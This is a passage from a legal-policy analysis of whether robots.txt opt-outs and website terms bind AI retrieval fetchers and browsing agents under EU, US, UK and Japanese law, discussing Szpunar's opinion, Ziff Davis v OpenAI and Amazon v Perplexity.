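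The factors also determine the status of the technical copies that the software makes. Szpunar considers these copies "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances. A copy made at the start can therefore become a legal problem because of what the model later writes. Guadamuz's objection to merging input and output is weaker for retrieval than for training, because training mixes one article with millions of others in a model's weights, while retrieval puts the article's own text into the model's input, and that text may appear in the answer seconds later.

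The expression route requires an answer to reuse the article's recognisable expression and to leave the reader with no reason to open the article. Many answers will meet only one of these requirements. A chatbot that quotes a single striking sentence has reused expression, but the reader still has reason to open the article. If a chatbot gives the date on which a swimming pool closes, the reader may have no reason to open the article, but the publisher has no claim because a date is only a fact. Many publishers complain of losing visits this way, and Szpunar's test covers that loss only where the answer has also taken the article's way of telling the story.

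Rijo notes that a close paraphrase can still reuse an article's form of expression, so changing the words does not make an answer safe. The test will be hard to apply to intermediate cases. In 2019 the Court used a similar idea for music, holding that a sample does not reproduce a recording if listeners can no longer recognise it by ear. With news, judges would have to decide how much of a story's form lies in its order, emphasis and choice of detail, and how much in its sentences. Short factual reports give a writer few such choices, so they contain less expression for a chatbot to copy. Bonadio, writing before the opinion, saw the case as part of a wider tension between publishers' economic rights and the technical needs of AI training and deployment.

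The making-available right has a higher threshold for infringement. A provider generally infringes it when the article's expression is systematically recognisable in answers to questions on the subject, so a single recognisable answer would not be enough.

The provider is responsible for these uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second condition closely follows one the Court set for YouTube in 2021, in a case about user-uploaded videos. The comparison is imperfect because YouTube hosts what other people post, while a chatbot's provider operates the system that writes the answer. KIberblick, which says the opinion leaves open what measures would be adequate, suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and checking the answer against the original.

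Like Company's example seems to fail the test. The dolphin article was free to read, so Gemini had no paywall to get around, and much of the summary was not in the article. According to Szpunar, Google also appears to have put appropriate measures in place. The Hungarian court will have to decide after the Court of Justice has interpreted the law. Invented details about a named singer's plans may well harm the publisher a chatbot attributes them to, but a right over the copying of expression offers no obvious remedy for text the publisher never wrote.

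### Why an open website is not consent

Google argued that publishers who leave articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers, and that a publisher who disagreed could block the bots. If accepted, this defence would have made most of this analysis unnecessary.

Advocate General Szpunar rejects this for a practical reason. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), a critique by a competition-law scholar, gives the best account of it. At point 227 of the opinion, Szpunar observes that bots that collect pages for chatbots do not differ fundamentally from those that index pages for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher who blocks those bots, through robots.txt or otherwise, may therefore affect how its site appears in search results. Leaving the site open could simply mean that the publisher wants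 people to find it.

The Court's earlier case law also tends to count against Google. In a 2016 case about out-of-print French books, the Court accepted implicit consent only in strictly defined circumstances. The author must actually know about the future use and how to prohibit it. A small publisher who has never heard of user-triggered fetchers would therefore not have given implicit consent.

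Other companies could argue that their situation differs from Google's. A newspaper can refuse ChatGPT-User, for example, without disappearing from Google Search, which weakens the argument that refusing does publishers too much harm. But a publisher would still have to know that name, and OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt. It is hard to infer consent when a publisher doesn't use an opt-out that the company may ignore.

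Schrepel accepts the facts in point 227 but uses them to argue against point 235. There, Szpunar defends the balance he strikes by saying that it leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position" with chatbot providers. Publishers can block scraping and sue over recognisable answers. Chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, so publishers should be able to charge for their articles.

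Bargaining strength depends on what each side can do if they don't reach a deal, which economists call the outside option. Schrepel argues that a publisher who blocks Google's bots risks losing the search traffic that brings most of its readers, while Google can use another publisher's article instead, so only Google can wait. If the potential loss of traffic is large enough to show that publishers have not consented, it also undermines their bargaining position.

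He also criticizes the opinion's use of evidence more broadly. By his count, 34 of its 239 points state a premise about the market, such as that individual licensing would be costly to arrange or that chatbots might complement the press more than they replace it. Eighteen of those points cite no source. The only figure in the rest is a marketing site's statistic on searches that end without a click, which Szpunar notes Google disputes. The opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined bargaining between publishers and Google since 2020, and it doesn't mention the investigation that the European Commission opened into the same conduct eleven months earlier.

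Schrepel concedes that lacking a source does not make these premises wrong, and several are standard. The criticism that points 227 and 235 conflict is more damaging, at least where Google is concerned. It applies less to a company whose bots a publisher can refuse without losing search traffic. Even then, if one national newspaper refuses, a chatbot can use another's account of an election. A local paper may be the only source for the pool closure, but a chatbot provider loses very little if it cannot answer a question about it.

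A reply could start from Szpunar's statement, in his introduction, that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of the consequences of AI. On that view, competition law should deal with Google if it forces publishers to choose between search traffic and control of their articles, and the press publishers' right need not expand to make up for it. This argument would defend his interpretation of Article 15, but not his claim that publishers already have a strong bargaining position.

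### Where an opt-out fits into the test

In Szpunar's test, a machine-readable opt-out could work as a rights reservation under Article 4, if retrieval counts as text and data mining, or as one of the technical measures that a chatbot must not circumvent.

The Court's press release mentions the mining exception only in connection with training. Neither factor in its account of retrieval depends on whether the publisher had reserved its rights. If the Court adopts that test, a service that lawfully accesses an article and reports only facts in its answer can make its technical copies without the publisher's permission. A reservation would change that only if the copies were lawful only because of Article 4. The publisher could then object even to an answer that gives only the date.

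Article 4 is unlikely to protect the answer itself. Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright*, which predates the opinion, argues that a chatbot's final answer hardly fits an exception for copies made solely for mining. A service whose answer replaces the article would therefore gain little from showing that the publisher had not opted out.

The second possibility would give robots.txt much more legal force. If the file counts as an effective technical measure, a fetcher that ignores it accesses the article unlawfully, and even a purely factual answer depends on an infringing copy.

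There are reasons to doubt that a robots.txt file counts as an effective technical measure. The press release gives a paywall as its example of such a measure. Under the EU's 2001 copyright directive, a technical measure is "effective" when it controls the use of a work through an access control or a protection process, such as encryption, that achieves its aim. A robots.txt file doesn't control the use of a work if a bot ignores it, and the protocol's specification states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation.

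The opposing argument starts from the purpose of the measures. Szpunar includes those that restrict extraction as well as access, and a robots.txt file exists to restrict automated collection. At point 227, he also groups robots.txt with "other measures designed to block those bots", but he is explaining there why publishers hesitate to block, which is a different question from whether the measure is effective.

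A 2021 judgment on framing, the display of images from one website inside another, can support either view. The Court held that rightsholders who want to limit framing must use effective technical measures, because individual users might otherwise struggle to find out whether the rightsholder objected. Taken literally, that favours technical measures over stated objections. The Court's reasoning is less persuasive for AI agents, because a fetcher can check a robots.txt file with one extra request, and the company operating it knows where to look.

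Until the Court settles this, a publisher who wants to rely on the access route would be safer with a server block than with robots.txt alone. If the newspaper's firewall blocked ChatGPT-User and the same service returned under another identity, the newspaper would have a good argument that the service had circumvented a barrier.

### The pool article under the opinion

In the live fetch, the result under Szpunar's test depends on details that the resident who asks about the pool might never notice.

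| What happens in the live fetch | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The fetcher reads the free article, and the answer gives the closing date | Free |
| The fetcher reads the free article, and the answer retells it closely enough to replace it | Reproduction |
| The fetcher gets around a paywall, and the answer gives only the date | Reproduction |
| The fetcher ignores a refusal in robots.txt, and the answer gives only the date | Unsettled |

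The newspaper's current robots.txt file does not disallow ChatGPT-User, so an ordinary question about the pool falls in the first row. Different wording could move it to the second. "Is the pool closing?" can be answered with a fact, but "Summarise the article about the pool" is a request for a retelling, as in Like Company. If the article is four plain paragraphs about a boiler repair, even a full summary may take little more than facts. A long feature on the families who learned to swim there would contain far more expression to copy, although a short answer would be less likely to replace it.

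The answer index is a harder case, because OAI-SearchBot copies the article before anyone has asked about it. Szpunar's test is designed for real-time retrieval, where one answer can be compared with one article. A stored copy may serve a hundred answers, some of which give the date while others follow the reporter's story closely. The Court would have to judge that copy by how the crawler got it or by the answers the system tends to produce. The second approach would suit the making-available right, which already depends on a systematic pattern. An index that gives the model the same passages whenever residents ask about the pool is more likely to produce such a pattern than scattered live fetches.

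A rights reservation is also most likely to matter at the indexing stage. According to *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, the Budapest Court of Appeal has already treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining under Article 4. If the Court of Justice took the same view, the newspaper could refuse OAI-SearchBot in its robots.txt file and have a legal basis for keeping the article out of OpenAI's index. The newspaper might still have no claim when ChatGPT-User fetches the same article live to give the resident the date.

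## When an opt-out has legal force in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan

The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have no general statutory opt-out like the one in the EU's 2019 Directive. If a newspaper in one of these countries refuses AI agents in its robots.txt file, the refusal binds a company only through another rule, such as copyright, a ban on breaking digital locks, a contract, or a law against entering computers without permission. A robots.txt file alone rarely meets the conditions of these rules.

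Suppose the newspaper with the pool article now also disallows ChatGPT-User in its robots.txt file, opting out of live fetches as well as training.

### Fair use of retrieved articles

In the United States, a company that copies an article without permission usually relies on fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Whether the owner objected is not one of them. In a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that a refusal of permission does not count against a use that is otherwise fair. Under copyright law, OpenAI therefore needed permission to copy the pool article unless the copy was fair use, regardless of whether the newspaper had refused.

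The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not, and was more doubtful that retrieval would qualify. It considered retrieval less likely to be "transformative" (putting the work to a new purpose) when a system summarises or abridges the news articles it finds instead of linking to them.

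This makes sense under the first and fourth factors. A live fetch differs from training because it selects the pool article to answer the resident's question, and the resident would have read the article for the same reason. The same report rejected requiring owners to opt out, because copyright ordinarily requires anyone using a work to get the owner's consent.

The report does not bind courts. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training on books was fair use, but neither case was about retrieval. The closest older case is the Associated Press's suit against Meltwater, a service that searched online news for its clients' keywords and sent them excerpts. In 2013 the court rejected Meltwater's fair use defence, largely because the excerpts served the same purpose as the news agency's own product.

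Meltwater also argued that websites without a robots.txt refusal had implicitly licensed its crawling. The judge disagreed, since that would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying. A Nevada court had accepted a similar argument in 2006, but the facts were unusual because the author suing Google knew about the tag that would have kept his pages out of its cache and chose not to use it. An opt-out therefore has a modest role in American copyright law, which is to defeat the argument that the publisher's silence was permission.

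An answer that gives only the closing date is much safer for OpenAI. American courts have sometimes allowed people to copy a whole work to reach its unprotected parts, as in a 1992 case about video game software.

### Whether robots.txt is a digital lock

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A publisher suing under it would have to show that robots.txt is such a measure and that ignoring it is circumvention.

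Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and PCMag, made this claim against OpenAI, alleging that GPTBot had collected its articles even though its sites' robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. In *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), the federal judge in Manhattan hearing the case dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025 for two reasons.

The first reason is that robots.txt does not meet the statute's definition of a measure that controls access. Such a measure, in its ordinary operation, requires a visitor to apply "information, or a process or a treatment" with the owner's authority to get in. A password does this, but a crawler can ignore robots.txt and still fetch the page. Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The second reason is that circumvention requires an act, such as decryption, that disables or gets past a measure, and OpenAI had at most disregarded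 an instruction.

Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 decision that treated a robots.txt file as a technological measure. The Internet Archive had built its Wayback Machine so that the file actually stopped users from seeing archived pages, and the court warned against generalising from the case.

The publisher then asked to amend its complaint to add that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had encouraged sites to use the file before reconfiguring GPTBot to ignore it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025) refused in a second *Opinion & Order*, because even on those facts the file works only if the bot's maker chooses to obey it. This is a strong answer to the argument that robots.txt is a lock, but it does not address the objection that OpenAI invited publishers to rely on the file and then ignored it.

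These are trial-court rulings, so other judges need not follow them, and they do not cover Ziff Davis's main copyright claims. They concern a training crawler, but their reasoning does not depend on training, so the same analysis would apply if OpenAI's live fetcher ignored the newspaper's file.

Technical barriers have much more legal force than opt-outs. Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI answer service, and SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping search results. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Reddit alleges that Perplexity used the tool to take snippets of Reddit posts from Google's results pages and put them in a retrieval database. Google protects those pages with SearchGuard, which uses JavaScript challenges and CAPTCHAs meant to keep automated visitors out.

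The court let most of the DMCA claims proceed, rejecting the defendants' argument that SearchGuard could not control access to text that any person could read. It reasoned that a barrier can admit people and exclude software, just as a door with facial recognition can open only for residents. The court also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented the barrier, because the company allegedly ran the queries. Reddit still has to prove these allegations. In a related case in California, another judge dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google had not described its licensing terms in enough detail.

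An American newspaper that wants to rely on section 1201 should therefore implement its opt-out as a firewall or a challenge page. Even then, the section mainly protects against unauthorized access. The court dismissed a further claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard does not control what anyone does with the text after getting it.

### Terms of service and public promises

A publisher can also use its terms of service to ban AI agents or to require visitors to follow its robots.txt file. To win a breach-of-contract claim, the publisher would have to show that the AI company agreed to the terms, broke them and caused harm by doing so, and that federal copyright law does not displace the claim.

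A publisher would face a serious obstacle in showing that OpenAI agreed to its terms when fetching a page live. American courts generally hold visitors to a website's terms only if they had notice of them and did something that counts as acceptance, such as clicking a button. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's live fetcher, requests one page without clicking anything. In January 2024 a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a data-collection company, from gathering public pages while logged out. A publisher could improve its position by sending OpenAI the terms in a letter, since a federal appeals court in 2004 held a company to a database's terms after it kept querying the database knowing what they were.

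Bright Data also defeated X, formerly Twitter. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports that X had not alleged any damage from Bright Data's access, which California contract law requires. The judge also found a conflict with copyright law. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) recounts his view that enforcing X's terms would let the company entrench its own "private copyright system." A newspaper that owns its articles is in a better position on that point than X, which was using a contract to control posts that mostly belong to other people.

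Another California judge took a more favourable view of website terms in March 2026. Reddit had sued Anthropic in state court for collecting its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, but the judge sent it back to state court. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the contract claim survived because Reddit's user agreement restricts methods of access and protects its technical infrastructure, which copyright does not do. At least before this judge, a term restricting how software accesses a site is therefore safer than one restricting how the text is used.

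The same case could give robots.txt itself legal force. Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit's site. This allegation supports a claim under California's unfair competition law, which covers fraudulent business practices, and the federal judge held that copyright law does not displace that claim. If it succeeds, the company would be bound by its own statement about the file.

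A law that enforces only voluntary promises gives a cautious company a reason to make fewer of them. Anthropic's policy on live fetches by Claude-User is a promise that someone could try to enforce. OpenAI has made no such promise for ChatGPT-User, so it is hard to call the company deceptive if it ignores an opt-out.

Courts have not settled whether copyright law pre-empts state-law claims over scraping. Reddit and Anthropic argued the question again in August 2026, this time before a state judge in San Francisco, who seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule (Miller, 2026, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*). Courts in New York have been less receptive to similar claims. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI, and the court in the SerpApi case dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment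 and unfair competition claims, in both cases because copyright law already covers the complaint.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

When a subscriber uses a browsing agent, the agent's maker may also be liable for breaking into a computer. The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under it must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or beyond the authorization it had, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

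A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over a free article usually fails because the plaintiff must show that the access was unauthorized. In 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the analytics company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the statute probably does not cover scraping pages open to everyone. It can cover access to password-protected accounts, which were at issue in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

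Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon objected that the agent did so without identifying itself. On 31 October 2025 Amazon's lawyers demanded that Perplexity stop letting the agent "covertly intrude" into Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued days later.

Amazon won at first, when a district judge barred Perplexity on 9 March 2026 from using AI agents in Amazon's systems. The judge relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 case about a company that had gathered Facebook users' data with their permission. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was not enough after Facebook had told the company to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that the district judge likewise pointed to Amazon's cease-and-desist letter.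 On that reading, a website's explicit refusal would override a customer's consent, which is close to giving the opt-out legal force.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. It held that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, because it was the customer who had accessed them. The court did not decide whose permission matters.

The court examined how the Assistant works. When a customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Access means entering a computer system, and here the customer's computer, not Perplexity's, entered Amazon's. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had sent messages through Facebook.

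Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant. The judges were not persuaded that this meant Perplexity had accessed Amazon, and they held that the software could not be the violator either, because the statute applies to persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they also worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent. A claim under California's equivalent statute failed for the same reason.

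The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges did not rule on authorization or loss, and left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site. An agent whose browser runs on the AI company's own machines is an obvious candidate, because those machines then contact the website. The same user instruction could therefore create different legal risks for the company behind the agent, depending on where the browser runs.

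The court also said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, says that if websites can enforce such terms freely, people risk liability for everyday browsing unless they check each site's rules. But he also asks why the law should not support Amazon's wishes when the company had made them very clear.

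Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, the factual record behind the August ruling may change.

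Amazon has also begun blocking Muse, Meta's shopping and browsing assistant. Constantin reports that users see a notice saying that unauthorized agents violate Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon is thus directing its refusal at the customer, who has a contract with the company, whereas Meta may not.

### The British opt-out that never became law

British copyright law has a text-and-data-mining exception only for non-commercial research. A commercial service that copies articles for retrieval must find another exception or get permission. The most likely one is the exception for temporary copies, which Parliament adopted before Brexit in the same terms as the EU rule. There are also exceptions for quotation and news reporting, but these suit a short attributed extract better than a retelling. An opt-out adds nothing here, because the newspaper keeps its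 rights whether or not it has a robots.txt file.

In December 2024 the government proposed to change that. Its preferred option was an exception for commercial mining that rightsholders could opt out of, modelled loosely on the EU's. Writers, musicians and publishers objected that they would have to ask for a right they already had. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 3 per cent supported the plan and 88 per cent wanted licences in every case. Organised campaigns can easily produce such lopsided results, but they also made the plan politically difficult.

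Parliament then used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to require a government report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Separately, the UK's competition regulator has given publishers some control over Google's AI features, under an order that binds only Google.

### Japan's test of enjoyment

Japan is often described as the country most welcoming to AI training because of Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act. The article, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, and gives data analysis as an example. The article covers commercial uses and contains no opt-out, but it does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

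Article 30-4 covers retrieval less readily than training. In March 2024 a council of experts under the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, adopted AI guidance that does not bind courts. According to the guidance, Article 30-4 does not apply when a developer copies works into a retrieval database so that answers can reproduce the works' creative expression, because the developer then has a purpose of enjoyment alongside the analysis. The exception may still cover the copying if the system is meant to give only facts from the works.

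The fallback is Article 47-5, which allows services that search for or analyse information to show small parts of published works with their results, and to make the copies this requires. The use must be minor, judged by factors such as the proportion and amount of the work shown, and must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Showing a line from the pool article beside the closing date could qualify, but a full summary that follows the reporter's wording probably could not.

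Under the guidance, an owner's objection does not by itself take a work outside Article 30-4. However, a robots.txt file that blocks AI crawlers can help show that the owner plans to sell the material as a database for analysis, if other circumstances also suggest this, such as past sales of similar databases. Collecting the site's data despite the block may then damage a real market and fall outside the exception.

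Under the regulations for Article 47-5, internet search services can rely on the exception only if they leave out material whose owner has barred its collection by recognised means, which include robots.txt. This is the closest any of the three countries comes to a statutory opt-out at inference, although it is less clear that a chatbot's fetcher counts as a search service under these rules. Japanese courts could clarify this in the lawsuits that the newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi filed against Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 over its use of their articles in answers. Nikkei and Asahi say that Perplexity ignored their robots.txt files.

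### Two test cases in three countries

In the table, "live fetch" means that ChatGPT-User requests the free pool article despite the new refusal in robots.txt. "Logged-in browsing" means that the agent works inside a subscriber's account although the newspaper's subscription terms forbid AI agents.

| Country | Live fetch | Logged-in browsing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The refusal has little force by itself. Fair use decides, and a close retelling is at risk. | Hacking law probably does not reach the maker of an agent that runs on the subscriber's computer. A contract claim is possible. |
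| United Kingdom | The service needs permission or an exception, with or without the refusal. | The subscriber may be in breach of contract. The maker's position under hacking law is open. |
| Japan | A factual answer is probably allowed. A retelling probably is not, and the refusal may count if the service is a search service. | The subscriber's consent probably answers a hacking claim. She may be in breach of contract. |

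The hacking laws differ on whose consent counts, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided. Japan's law on unauthorised access exempts anyone who uses a password with the consent of either the site's administrator or the password's owner, so the subscriber can let her agent in. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires consent from someone entitled to control access to the data. Controlling her password probably doesn't give the subscriber the right to decide who else may enter the newspaper's system. If it doesn't, a clear refusal from the newspaper would be important evidence against the agent's maker.

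The British Act does not require a password barrier either. Under its wording, a robots.txt refusal could even help show that a fetcher lacked consent to read a free page. But the offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that knowledge when the newspaper shows the page to everyone else.

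## Whether an agent acting for a user is a crawler or a browser

Robots.txt often has little legal force, so its effect depends largely on whether AI companies choose to obey it. Most large AI companies obey it for their crawlers but make an exception for software that fetches a page because a user asked a question. They argue that such software is more like a browser, and browsers have never checked robots.txt. If they are right, a newspaper that disallows ChatGPT-User is applying a rule for crawlers to software that isn't a crawler.

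### What the standard counts as a crawler

RFC 9309 (Koster et al.), the formal version of robots.txt, describes crawlers as "automated clients", such as a search engine's crawler that follows links from page to page to build an index. It also mentions browsers, as clients that display web pages. The standard was written because site owners may find it inconvenient if crawlers visit everything on a site.

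A live fetch by ChatGPT-User fits neither description well. As with a crawler, software picks the address and sends the request. But in the simplest case it requests one page, follows no links, builds no index and, unlike a browser, doesn't display the page to anyone.

Alex Kozak, who once worked on copyright policy at Google, points out in Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* that the standard never defines "crawler" the way a contract or statute would. He writes that for decades people understood the word to mean a system that requests addresses in bulk and picks the next one by a programmed method. A single fetch for a user falls outside that meaning. Kozak still thinks it may be sensible to extend the standard to agents that users direct, or to write separate rules for them.

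Google similarly distinguishes crawlers, which automatically discover and scan websites, from fetchers, which typically make a single request on behalf of a user. An agent that opens thirty pages to complete one errand is hard to classify under these definitions because it acts for a user but makes many requests.

The ambiguity matters most for robots.txt rules that name no specific agent. If a newspaper wrote `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /` in 2012, OpenAI can fairly ask whether the newspaper meant to refuse a reader's AI assistant. A newspaper that disallows ChatGPT-User by name leaves no such doubt. A company that ignores that rule has decided that the newspaper should not have a say, and it needs a better reason than that its agent is not a crawler.

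### The companies' stated rules

| Company | Fetcher | Stated treatment of robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent and other user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignore it |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | May bypass it |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows it |

Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI's documentation presented robots.txt as a control for all three of its bots, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The new version presents it as a control for only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, and explains that users initiate ChatGPT-User's visits. Four months earlier, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* had reported that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped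 when a site refused it. People were already asking ChatGPT questions then, so the change reflects a new policy more than a new kind of request.

Google gives the same reason for its exemption, which covers very different products. Read Aloud fetches a single page and reads it out to a user, and Google Messages fetches pages to show previews of links. Feedfetcher collects news feeds for Google News, and Google itself describes this as "crawling". PPC Land reports that on 20 March 2026 Google extended the exemption to Google-Agent, its name for agents that run on Google's own machines, navigate websites and perform actions for users.

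Meta described its fetcher in 2024 as performing "user-initiated fetches of individual links". Meta's current description adds that the fetcher supports "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", and keeps the exemption. But improving Meta's agents is Meta's purpose, not something a user requests by asking about a swimming pool. A fetch becomes less like the user's own browsing as it serves more of the company's purposes.

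Perplexity says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt because a user requested the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Chen and colleagues note that xAI takes no position in its documentation.

Anthropic says its system will not retrieve a site's content to answer a user's query if the site disallows Claude-User, but warns that disallowing it may make the site less visible. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026) dates this documentation to about 20 February 2026. The promise covers Anthropic's crawlers and fetchers, but may not extend to the browsers Anthropic hosts for Claude.

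### The browser argument

Perplexity made the fullest public case for the exemption in August 2025, after Cloudflare accused it of disguising its software to get around websites' refusals. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) compares an AI assistant to a human assistant who looks something up because someone asked. Applied to the pool article, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The resident may read the article.
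2. The resident may use a tool to read it.
3. An AI agent that fetches the article at the resident's request is such a tool.
4. Robots.txt is for crawlers, and a tool that someone uses to read a page is not a crawler.
5. Therefore, robots.txt does not apply to the agent's request.

The first premise is true of a free article, which the newspaper's server sends to anyone who requests it. The newspaper probably hopes readers will see its advertisements or subscribe, but it doesn't require them to do either to read the article.

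The second premise is also hard to reject, because everyone who reads the web uses software to do it. Blind people use screen readers, and others use programs that translate pages or remove advertisements. Publishers have challenged some of these tools in court. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that offering an ad blocker was not unfair competition, although in 2025 it revived a copyright claim by the publisher Axel Springer over changes an ad blocker makes to a page's code. But few people would say an ad blocker should check robots.txt before its user opens a page.

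Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A screen reader reads out a page that someone has chosen. ChatGPT starts with a question and may choose the page itself, so the resident may not know the newspaper exists. The model processes the article and gives the resident two sentences about it. Chen and colleagues think that giving the page to software instead of the user "arguably brings it under robots.txt". They liken AI search agents to browsers when they fetch a page, to proxies that rewrite pages when they convert it for the model, and to shared caches when they reuse it for other people. No existing rule covers all three roles, so each company decides which rules to follow.

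Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant is a reasonable reply. If the resident asked a friend to read the newspaper and report back, the friend would not need the newspaper's permission to summarise the article. But this reasoning would also exempt ordinary crawlers, because a person may read every page of a website and take notes. Robots.txt exists because doing this by machine on a large scale has different consequences. To justify an exemption, a company has to show both that a human could have done the same thing and that its agent's behaviour stays close to a reader's.

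An agent can be both a crawler and a reader's tool, although the fourth premise treats the two as mutually exclusive. If the resident asks for a history of the town's pools and the agent follows links through sixty articles in the newspaper's archive, it is working for a reader and also following links as Koster and colleagues say search engine crawlers do.

### Lost visits, repeated fetches and stored copies

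Publishers object that the user may never visit the site. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary 1 per cent of the time. A reader with an ad blocker also sees no advertisements but still visits the newspaper's site, where the newspaper can ask for a subscription or offer another story.

Cloudflare's defaults reflect this concern. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked agents from pages that carry advertisements on newly added domains, unless the owner chooses otherwise. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement indicates the owner wanted a person to see the page. Cloudflare's category of agents includes ChatGPT-User as well as Claude or Gemini operating a Chrome browser, so the category does not distinguish between fetching a page for a chatbot and browsing for a user.

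A newspaper that loses advertising has good reason to want control over agents, but the loss does not show that an agent is a crawler. The newspaper would lose the same visit if the resident heard the closing date from a neighbour or on the radio. The loss supports a rule about AI answers that replace visits, but that rule need not be the one written for crawlers.

A second objection is that one question can lead to many fetches. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic typically sent one request per question about a page, while xAI typically sent six. An agent researching a broad question may also visit many sites. Each site might receive only one request, which is little burden, but the user didn't choose those sites and may never learn that the agent visited most of them.

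Stored copies are a more serious problem for the browser argument. Perplexity stresses that its user-driven agents do not store what they fetch, but some other companies' services do, and they use the copies to answer other people's questions. Those companies are then answering from a collection built from earlier users' requests, which is close to a search index. Shared caches have long been part of the web, but they come with their own machine-readable instruction, the Cache-Control header, which specifies how long software may reuse a page. A company that wants its agent treated as a browser with a cache should follow that header, but Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignore it.

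The best argument for the exemption is that, without it, websites could choose their readers' tools. Perplexity warns of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on "whether your chosen tools have been blessed by infrastructure controllers". Cloudflare serves more than a fifth of web domains, so its default settings can block a new assistant from many sites whose owners never considered the matter. Companies could also block agents to stop customers from comparing prices. For some disabled people, an agent may be the only practical way to use a cluttered page.

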